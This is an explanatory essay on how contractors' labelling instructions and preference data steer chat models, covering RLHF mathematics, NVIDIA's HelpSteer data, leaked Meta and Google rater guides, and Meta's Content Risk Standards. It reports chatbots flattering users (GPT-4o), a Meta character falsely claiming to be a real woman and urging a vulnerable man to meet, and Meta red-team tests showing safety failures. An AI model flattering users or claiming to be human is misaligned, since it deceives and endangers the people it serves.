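# Contractors' labelling instructions as the working specification of AI models

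## How instructions to raters become a training signal

AI developers shape how their chat models behave partly by paying people to write answers for the models to imitate and to judge the answers the models produce. These people are called raters, though companies also call them annotators, labellers, contributors or tutors. Raters often work through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages them on the developer's behalf, such as GlobalLogic or Scale AI, which owns the platform Outlier. Each project gives raters instructions, meaning the guides, scoring criteria and worked examples that define a good answer for that project. Most of these instructions are confidential. Several developers also publish a specification, a document about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

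The two kinds of text have different readers and may disagree. When they do, which one the model follows depends on how raters' judgments enter its training. That process is determined partly by contracts and filters and partly by fairly simple mathematics.

### One task, from prompt to dataset

A developer that wants human judgments usually finds a vendor and signs a contract, and the two then agree on instructions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and gives as an example the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The judgments then arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks. The developer spends the first weeks calibrating and expects to discard more of the early batches than the later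 ones.

Outsiders see hardly any of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA, and one of them is documented in enough detail to trace a single task from start to finish.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from real conversations. For example, NVIDIA had two different models from a pool of 17 answer a coding question that a ChatGPT user had volunteered to a public collection. Three to five raters supplied by Scale AI, all with work experience in software engineering, then independently compared the answers. Each chose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both answers as invalid. Each also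 wrote a sentence or two of justification.

Raters apply the instructions when they choose between answers. In addition to its general guidelines, NVIDIA asked the coding raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and asked the raters of non-English conversations to penalise answers in the wrong language. Raters could search the web but could not use AI tools. If two programs both work and only one has comments, a programmer with no instructions might well prefer the one without, because it is shorter. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the comments count in an answer's favour. If raters comply, a model trained on their labels will tend to comment its code, a preference that comes from whoever wrote the instruction and that the raters may not share.

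NVIDIA then removed every task on which even one rater had marked the answers invalid. For the rest, it kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the task if those three still lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. So if four raters gave +2, +2, +3 and −2 (invented scores), the −2 would be discarded and the task would enter the dataset as +2. This removes careless scores, but also the score of a careful rater whose three colleagues have all misread the instructions in the same way, because NVIDIA selected scores only by how closely they agreed. The final dataset had 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

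The vendor that recruits raters can also influence their judgements. Scale AI's raters mostly expressed firm preferences, with scores clustering around −2 and +2. Scores for non-English conversations, from raters recruited by another vendor, Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, but add that the non-English prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. If the first explanation is right, raters also follow guidance that the developer did not write and may never have read.

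Developers and vendors check whether raters follow the instructions. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, about 200 contractors in the United States worked from guidelines that defined every level of every rating and gave annotated examples. Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides the best direct evidence in the series that raters do follow the guidelines. The researchers had a language model sort the reasons that raters wrote down, and 90.1% of the justifications mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance worked. It is some evidence of that, but raters know which reasons the guidelines favour, and one who prefers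 an answer for its tone can still write about its accuracy.

### From labels to a trained model

The raters' output reaches the model by two routes, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes briefly. The company takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on ideal answers that people or existing models have written. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

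Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate ideal answers by raising the probability it gives to each example answer. Lambert shows that this is mathematically the same as pulling the model's distribution of answers towards the distribution in the examples. The instructions therefore pass into the model quite directly. If a guide led raters to put a warning in nine out of ten medical answers (again an invented figure), a model that fitted the examples perfectly would include warnings at the same rate.

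The other route uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better, though both may have been bad. Because no developer can buy enough labels to cover everything users will ask, the developer uses the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

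Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to one. Only the difference matters, since adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. During training, each label carries a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, and the reward model's scores shift so as to make the average loss small. The effect, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains in a passage on RLHF, is to move the predicted probabilities towards the rates at which people actually chose each answer. If raters prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the scores settle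 where

r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

One more ingredient is the penalty for drift. A reward model is only an approximation, and a chat model that chases its scores without restraint can end up producing repeated text or switching languages halfway through. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The strength of the penalty is a number, β. Lambert derives the best possible model under this compromise: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Divide the result for A by the result for B and the rescaling cancels, which leaves

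new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

This is the whole path from the rater's choice to the model's behaviour, at least in theory.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users ask about a mild symptom. Answer A cautiously recommends seeing a doctor, while answer B just explains the likely cause. The instructions favour A, and raters choose it 90% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by nine. A model that initially chose A over B 20% of the time would then choose it about 69% of the time.

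If only 60% of the labels comply, the instruction has a weaker effect. The gap falls to about 0.41 and the same model reaches just 27%. If the developer reverses the instruction to favour the direct answer, and 90% of the labels again comply, the effect also reverses. The gap is then −2.2 and the model almost never gives the cautious answer.

| Labels that prefer the cautious answer | Reward gap | Final share of cautious answers, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
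|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% (instruction reversed, 90% comply) | −2.20 | 3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The right-hand column shows that when the penalty for drift is weak, even a 60% majority is enough to make the cautious answer dominant. Inconsistent compliance by raters therefore offers little protection against a bad instruction.

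These calculations leave out what raters would have preferred without any instruction. If 70% of them would have preferred the cautious answer anyway, the gap would already have been 0.85, and the instruction accounts for only the remaining 1.35. Reversing the instruction also might not produce an equal and opposite gap, because raters who like caution may follow an instruction against it less faithfully. The gap would then change sign but shrink.

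Combining several raters has the opposite effect. If the developer takes a majority vote among three raters who each independently comply 90% of the time, the vote complies 97.2% of the time, and the gap grows from 2.2 to about 3.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgments to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Disagreement among raters who extend the designers' judgments is mostly noise, and a developer may as well remove it by voting, but if raters represent the public, their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn. Coyne also points out that many instructions don't specify which role raters have. A rater judging whether an answer is harmful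 may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and the labels then mix all three.

Some of what raters record never reaches the model. The basic formula uses only which answer won, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary choice. Meta's Llama 2 instead added a term to the loss that required a larger gap in score where the preference was stronger. Careful instructions on when to call an answer "much better" would therefore matter a good deal for Llama 2 but hardly at all for Anthropic's early work.

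The formulas describe an ideal. A real reward model has to generalise from its comparisons to prompts that no rater ever saw, and real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum. Raters are also more likely to depart from an instruction when it is hard to apply, so their departures are not random. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts for any actual model, although the sign of the gap should be fairly robust.

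### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

Developers also collect ratings that they do not use for training. They have people compare a new version of a model with the old one, or they give the new version to a small group of users and observe the results (an A/B test). In principle, these ratings only measure the model, and any instructions to the raters do not affect the reward.

Evaluation results can shape the product, because companies use them to decide which version to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this kind of flattery at the time, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But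 the standard evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it based on their response.

OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new reward signal during training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. It also normally looks at thumbs ratings in its A/B tests. The ordinary users who gave these ratings had no guide to follow, so part of the reward, and then the decision to launch, bypassed both the published specification and any instructions to raters.

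A single decision to ship or hold a model based on measurement carries at most one bit of information, while a training dataset like NVIDIA's carries tens of thousands of separate choices about particular answers. A developer can reject a model for being too flattering, but that decision cannot teach the model which sentence was flattering. Measurement becomes more like training when a developer does it constantly. Lambert reports that leading laboratories pick a few key evaluations and work to improve their scores on them, and that evaluation after the first stage of training depends heavily on human judgment. When developers consult the same human ratings for hundreds of small decisions about data and settings, those decisions add up to something like a slow form of training.

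The line between using ratings for evaluation and using them for training may also be less firm than a company describes it. Google Search is an example from outside chat models. Hobo Web's *How human quality raters are used*, a page on a search-marketing site, quotes a document from the United States government's antitrust case against Google, according to which human raters' scores are part of the data behind one of Google's ranking models. Google had long described those scores as a way to benchmark its results, and had said that they do not directly affect any individual website's ranking. Both can be true, since a score can train the ranking system without directly moving the page that received it, but Google's description gave readers little reason to suspect that the scores were used in training.

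### What would make a text operative

A published specification can differ from the instructions used in training, though OpenAI's began as something close to them. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and for the "AI trainers", or raters, who work on RLHF. Two years later, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) called it "an interface, not an implementation". The document is mainly for human readers and describes the behaviour that the company wants, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. It leaves out the details of training and some internal policy distinctions.

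OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalise in unintended ways. OpenAI does not list rater instructions that differ from the Spec, although these could presumably count as accidentally teaching the wrong thing. Lambert observes that nobody outside the companies can check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received, or how exactly the Model Spec translates into data collection.

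The operative specification is the text that determines what training rewards, whatever the company calls it. Three tests can show how far a given text meets this definition.

One test is to ask whether changing the text would change the reward. If rewriting one sentence, with everything else unchanged, shifts the share of labels favouring each answer, the reward gap shifts too, and the text has some influence on the model. If nothing shifts, the text has no effect on training, however sincerely the company means it. A published specification can pass this test indirectly, for instance if staff revise the rater instructions every time the specification changes. The instructions would then be the means by which the specification takes effect, so it would be wrong to call them a rival to it.

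That is why conflicts between texts are informative. When a public document discourages flattery and a project guide asks raters to prefer the warmer answer, the labels can follow only one of them, and that text is the operative one on that point. Which text they follow depends largely on gold labels, the answers that a developer or vendor fixes in advance to check its raters. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' gold labels as a clear sign that the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgments. A rater who can lose work by missing the gold label will learn to match it, and so will follow whatever text was in the mind of whoever set the gold labels. This test of which text is operative works only where two texts disagree.

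Finally, a guide's influence depends on how much of the training signal comes from labels made under it. OpenAI says that its reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users, among other things. It also says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the result, but its account does not give the weights. In the invented example, 90% compliance multiplied the odds of the cautious answer by nine. If the reward model behind that figure supplied only a tenth of the total reward, and the other signals were equal for both answers, the reward gap would shrink from 2.2 to 0.22 and the odds would rise by only about a quarter. A guide can therefore determine every label on its own project and still have little effect on the finished model. Much of the remaining reward may come from automatic checks of mathematics and code,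 or from judgments by another AI model.

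## Leaked Scale AI and Outlier documents, chiefly for Meta

Most of what outsiders know about the instructions behind Meta's chatbots comes from leaks to two news organisations. Business Insider reported on several sets of contractors' guides between May and September 2025, and Reuters reported on a much longer internal rule book that August. Meta usually answered reporters' questions, so readers can compare what the company told raters with what it told the public on the same subject, often within the same few weeks.

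### Confidential files on open links

In June 2025 Business Insider found 85 Google Docs, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI from such documents, including some it had labelled confidential. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the open files also contained sensitive information about thousands of Scale's own contractors. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.

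At least seven of the documents were manuals for work on Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. They described faults, such as Bard's difficulty with complex questions, and told contractors how to deal with them. Even when a manual like this agrees completely with the developer's published specification, it describes what is wrong with the current model rather than the model the developer wants. If a chatbot's answers were too short, for example, its developer might tell raters to favour long ones for a few months, and somebody who found only that manual would misunderstand the developer's general policy.

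Scale also tried to hide from contractors which client they were working for, though some of the manuals still carried Google's branding. A rater who doesn't know whose model is being trained cannot look up that company's published specification and has only the project guide to follow.

Meta's files included audio clips for training chatbots to speak, sorted into good and bad examples, and standards for how expressive the speech should be. Such examples are instructions too, but they are hard to check against a public policy. A rater may learn from a bad example to dislike a certain tone, even if nobody wrote down what the tone is or why Meta wanted to avoid it.

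### Two tiers of sensitive prompts

The written rules were more explicit about sensitive subjects. In early May 2025 Business Insider reported on Scale AI documents for Meta's chatbots, which Mr Branding's *New Documents Expose Meta's Complex AI Filters for Sensitive Content* (2025) summarises. Contractors sorted users' prompts into two tiers. They rejected anything involving hate, child abuse or explicit sex. They let milder prompts through, such as discussions of gender, concerns about young people and mild conspiracy theories, but flagged them for more careful review.

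In one worked example, a user wanted the chatbot to act out a date between characters from a controversial novel. Meta told contractors to reject the prompt, partly because the novel centres on the exploitation of a minor. A general rule against explicit sex might not have covered this prompt, because a date need not be explicit. Contractors had to consider where the characters came from as well as what the user wanted the characters to do. Raters' guides contain this kind of detail, which short public policies tend to leave out.

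It is less clear how telling contractors to reject a prompt affected the model. If they skipped the prompt, Meta would have got no example answer or preference label, so the model would have learned nothing from it about how to respond. If they wrote or preferred a refusal, the model would have learned to refuse.

In a separate voice project, contractors recorded conversations in playful or emotional tones so that Meta's AI could adopt different moods and personas. They might ask it to talk like a wizard or an excited student. Sex, politics, violence, real people and impersonations were off limits, so flirtatious role play had to stop before it became sexual. Some contractors said they often could not tell what was allowed, and that some prompts encouraged exchanges that felt unusually personal.

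The 46-page guide *Air Galoshes Safety SFT* gave raters less discretion, ordering them to apply its categories of harmful and benign material instead of their personal judgment about what is harmful. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, so the raters were presumably writing example answers. This is a pure case of what Coyne calls extending the designers' judgment. A rater who thought a category on the benign list was dangerous still had to treat it as benign, and the resulting data would not show the disagreement. The guide contained only one absolute ban, so nearly everything else depended on how it defined its categories, and whoever wrote those definitions made most of the policy.

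Meta's public chatbots did not necessarily follow the same rules. In April 2025, shortly before the tiered instructions came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. Meta replied that such incidents were atypical and came from forced testing rather than ordinary use. Contractors on at least some projects were rejecting explicit sex while Meta's chatbots were producing it for reporters. The labels from those projects may never have reached the models in question or may have been too few to matter, or the models may have failed to generalise from them. A different document may also have governed romantic characters, and in August Reuters described one that did.

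### Chatbots that message first

Before that, in July, Business Insider reported on Project Omni, which Meta ran through another vendor, Alignerr, to teach chatbots to contact users without being asked. The chatbots were characters that anyone could create in Meta's AI Studio. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* quotes a sample from the guidelines in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers to recommend a film.

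Contractors used an internal Meta tool called SRT to simulate these messages and judge their quality. They checked that each message was relevant and friendly and followed the rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. The chatbot was supposed to draw on earlier conversations, keep a consistent personality, and avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them first.

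A chatbot could send follow-ups only to a user who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it had to stop if the user did not reply to the first one. These limits are probably weak evidence about training, because ordinary software can count messages and days more reliably than a language model that had learned the rule from examples. Raters could influence the content and tone of the message. Leaked guides often mix both kinds of rule, so a rule's presence in a guide doesn't show that Meta relied on raters to enforce it.

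Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages. Its spokesperson said that the feature let people "continue exploring topics of interest" and have more meaningful conversations. The guidelines for contractors were more explicit about the commercial aim, describing a project that would provide value for users and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

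These two accounts are compatible, since a message about film music can be pleasant to receive and also bring somebody back to Instagram. But they might lead raters to make different choices. A rater who has read that the aim is retention has a reason, which Meta's public statement alone would not provide, to prefer whichever of two equally friendly messages is harder to leave unanswered. The guide may have mentioned retention only as background, in which case the effect would be small and the criteria contractors used to score the messages would be what mattered.

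It is also unclear whether Omni's ratings were used to train the chatbots or only to evaluate them. Engadget calls Omni a training project, while The Decoder describes contractors simulating and evaluating messages. Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of the features were already public.

### The rule book behind the projects

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both articles as part of a prize-winning entry. The standards ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Staff and contractors used them to decide what counted as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta confirmed that the document was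 genuine.

This makes the standards the closest known link between Meta's policy staff and its raters. They covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, whereas a vendor's guide covers one project. People writing project guides would plausibly have started from the standards, although no leaked text shows which guides drew on them.

The most notorious provision allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The standards also permitted romantic role play with minors and compliments on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The prompt about the novel, which the Scale documents told contractors to reject, involved a fictional minor whom the user wanted to bring into a date. In the conversations that the standards allowed, the minor was the user. A contractor could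 therefore have followed both texts by rejecting the prompt about the novel and accepting a romantic conversation with a real teenager.

The other rules also use examples to draw fine distinctions. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One acceptable example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could write false claims about a living member of the British royal family if they added a disclaimer. If asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, a chatbot could instead show her holding an enormous fish. For a prompt about children fighting, a picture of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic picture of one girl impaling another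 was not.

The standards forbade definitive medical advice in language such as "I recommend", but a chatbot could tell somebody that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. Meta's staff wrote in the document that this was allowed, though obviously wrong, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta's public position on accuracy was fairly close to its internal one. Its chats opened with a warning that the information might be inaccurate, and Meta had pointed to similar disclaimers the month before, when reporters asked about the safety of Project Omni.

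The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called documents like this "some of the best documentation out there" of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and found it frustrating, if understandable, that Meta had kept the standards confidential. They are an excellent guide to what Meta would tolerate, but a weaker one to what its chatbots would usually do, because they set out permissions. Meta's own text acknowledged that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A rater who checks only for violations will pass both an accurate answer about cancer and the one about crystals. The risk rules then reward the two equally, and which one training favours depends on other instructions. Presumably a project on the quality of medical answers would have favoured the accurate one.

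For romantic chatbots, though, the other instructions may have pushed the other way. Suppose the safety rules permit both an affectionate reply and a neutral one, and raters looking for warmth choose the affectionate reply 60% of the time (an invented figure). As in the earlier example, a majority of that size can make the favoured answer dominant when the penalty for drift is weak. Permitting a reply can therefore matter a great deal, because it allows another preference to determine how often the model gives that reply.

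Some evidence suggests that Meta had such a preference. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

The standards also placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had had a stroke and was often confused, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later.

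The missing rule cannot by itself explain why the chatbot claimed to be human, since no instruction is known to have rewarded such claims. A model can make them because it first learned from human-written text, or because of the character it is told to play. But a contractor who checked such a claim against the standards would have found no reason to mark it as a violation. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings and telling users they were real.

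### Meta's replies and its new rules

Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited both content that sexualised children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, including those allowing false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the new version.

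Stone's answer implies that Meta had two sets of rules, the policies he was citing and a document that contradicted them. Both could have existed, but staff and contractors were using the document, so the policies could affect training only to the extent that somebody passed them on in another form. The approvals also make the passages hard to dismiss as one writer's carelessness. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office said that the company had not revised the standards until Reuters made them public. Meta says it revised them slightly earlier, before Reuters published but only after Reuters had asked about them.

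In January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children, filed internal Meta messages from 2024 in court. According to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, and its global head of safety agreed. In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that chatbots should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that month, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". By March, employees were discussing romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

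Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and said that even these messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots be unavailable to younger users. The filing contained nothing Zuckerberg had written himself. But a year later Reuters found roughly the same line between explicit sex and romance in the standards. The worst worked examples may well have been mistakes, as Meta said, but it seems more likely that Meta allowed romance deliberately.

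Contractors had new guidelines by the end of September 2025. Business Insider obtained them, and Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes an excerpt. The guidelines barred anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also barred romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. Chatbots could no longer advise minors about romantic or intimate physical contact.

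According to Fox News, the guidelines still allowed chatbots to discuss exploitation in an academic or preventive context, explain in general terms how grooming works, and give minors non-sexual advice about social problems. These exceptions matter because a rater who rewarded every refusal would teach the model to turn away a child asking for help or a parent trying to recognise a threat.

Stone told Business Insider that the new rules reflected Meta's policy of prohibiting sexualised or romantic role play involving minors, and that the company had additional guardrails. The policies he described in August had covered "sexualized role play". If Fox News has paraphrased him accurately, the mention of romantic role play is new, and the old standards had allowed it. By then Meta was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several makers of companion chatbots,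 and from Senator Josh Hawley, who had demanded the 200-page rule book in August. Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, citing a technical problem, and later began to hand over documents.

Changing a guide does not immediately change a model, however, because new instructions apply only to new labels, and the old labels stay in the data until somebody removes them. For example, a dataset might contain 8,000 old labels, 60% of which favour a certain style of reply. If Meta then banned the style and collected 2,000 new labels, of which only 10% favoured it, the combined set would have 5,000 labels for the style and 5,000 against. A reward model trained on that set would neither favour nor penalise the style, even though 90% of the new labels followed the ban. Meta may have deleted or relabelled its old data, as a careful developer would, but it has not said.

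Companies can also change a product in quicker ways than retraining it. In January 2026 Meta blocked teenagers from using its AI characters until it had built a new version. The block protected teenagers regardless of what the raters' guidelines had achieved.

### From the guide to the model

The leaks show what Meta and its vendors told raters. Meta confirmed that the Content Risk Standards were authentic, and its spokespeople responded to the reports on Omni and the September guidelines without disputing that those texts were real. It is much harder to establish what happened to the raters' work afterwards.

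Meta has confirmed in general terms that contractors' work is connected to training. In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contractors who had reviewed real conversations with Meta's AI through Outlier and Alignerr. They said they often saw users' names, phone numbers and selfies. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) quotes Meta's reply that it works with contractors "to help improve training data quality". This is good evidence that contractors' judgments affected what went into training, but it does not show whether a given project's labels were used as examples to imitate, to train a reward model or only to filter out bad conversations, nor which version of which model they were used for.

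Meta's public account of its data is even more general. The company says that it trains its AI mostly on unlabelled text, images, audio and video, and that any labels may show things like topic, safety or human ratings. Models generally learn from trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data. A developer uses most of those tokens to teach a model language and facts, then uses far less data to shape how it answers. Comparing the tiny output of a contractor project with the total is therefore misleading. The weight of human ratings at the later stage would be more relevant, but Meta's page does not give it.

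A vendor's prominence is also not a reliable guide to its influence. Shortly before the Google Docs were exposed, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. OpenAI then cut its ties with Scale, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. The statement is plausible, though it was convenient for OpenAI, which was leaving a vendor that a competitor now nearly half owned. Thousands of leaked pages from one vendor could still represent a modest share of what any single client's model learned from.

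In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Outlier workers described collecting copyrighted artwork from the internet. The purpose was unclear, but it was apparently to train an AI model to make pictures. Their assignment document told them in capitals not to use AI-generated images and to select only hand-drawn, painted or illustrated work. These workers were collecting data rather than rating answers, so their instructions determined which pictures could enter a dataset that a model might later learn from.

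Meta's own tests are the best available check on the finished product. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for New Mexico about an internal report dated June 6, 2025, in which testers tried to make a Meta chatbot break the rules. The chatbot failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of tests on suicide and self-harm. Meta had not released the tested product, as Axios noted in its headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). NYU Tandon attributed the failures to Meta's chatbots in general in its own headline, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

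Testers trying to cause failures find more of them than ordinary users do, so the two-thirds figure probably overstates how often the chatbot would have failed in everyday use. A month before the date of that report, Business Insider had described instructions under which Meta's contractors rejected child abuse prompts outright. However clear that rule was to the contractors, it had not made this chatbot reliable when testers tried to make it fail. Meta said it held the product back because of the test results.

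## GlobalLogic's instructions to Gemini raters

Less has leaked about Google's chatbot, Gemini, than about Meta's. Apart from the older Bard manuals, the leaks are mostly raters' own accounts and sentences that journalists quoted. Many of these raters work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google Search and added "super raters" for Google's AI products in 2023. Super raters judge and rewrite AI answers, and many hold master's degrees or doctorates, according to PhoneArena's *Google's contractor layoffs reveal the messy human side of the AI boom*.

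GlobalLogic does not always recruit the raters itself. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that about 90 other contractors were recruiting for such work, and many of them competed for contracts with GlobalLogic. An instruction from Google may therefore pass through two companies before a rater reads it.

### The rule against skipping

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had passed on a new rule from Google. Until then, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field.

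Raters could still skip a task in two cases, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. They could skip it if it was "completely missing information", such as the full prompt or response, or if it contained harmful content that they had to sign special consent forms to assess.

One contractor objected in internal correspondence that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone ...". Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only supposed to rate what they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, its new benchmark for factual accuracy, which checks answers against documents supplied with the question. It would therefore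 not catch a mistake about heart disease in a chat where the user had supplied no documents.

Google's main point is reasonable, since a rater who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer ignores half the question. Choosing one answer overall is harder, because the rater has to combine judgments about the parts they understood with judgments about the parts they didn't.

Suppose raters compare two answers about a rare heart condition, one correct but badly laid out and the other neat but wrong. Specialists choose the correct one 90% of the time, and raters who can judge only the layout choose it 30% of the time (all these figures are invented). If only specialists label the pair, the reward gap is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of the correct answer. If specialists supply only 30% of the labels, the correct answer wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48% of comparisons, and the gap falls to about −0.08,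 so the reward model would learn almost nothing about which answer was right.

This comparison slightly overstates the benefits of the old rule. Skipping a task improves accuracy only if a specialist then rates it, and GlobalLogic may not have had a specialist for every subject. The old rule also would not have stopped raters who wrongly believed they understood cardiology. Experiments would be needed to measure how often non-experts prefer the neat wrong answer.

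The effect of the new rule depends largely on how Google used the raters' notes, which it did not explain. If Google used a note to disregard the rater's view on accuracy, or to send the task to a specialist as well, the rule would do little harm and would produce extra feedback on format. But a standard reward model does not use such notes, so they have no effect unless somebody acts on them.

In its 2023 guidelines for Bard, Google had already told raters at two other vendors, Appen and Accenture, that they did not need to check facts rigorously, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

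### Half the time for each task

In September 2025, the Guardian published interviews with ten people who had rated Google's AI. In a typical task, a rater compared two answers to the same prompt against the project's guidelines. The workers said that the time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and that the guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a GlobalLogic rater from the same interviews who had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used".

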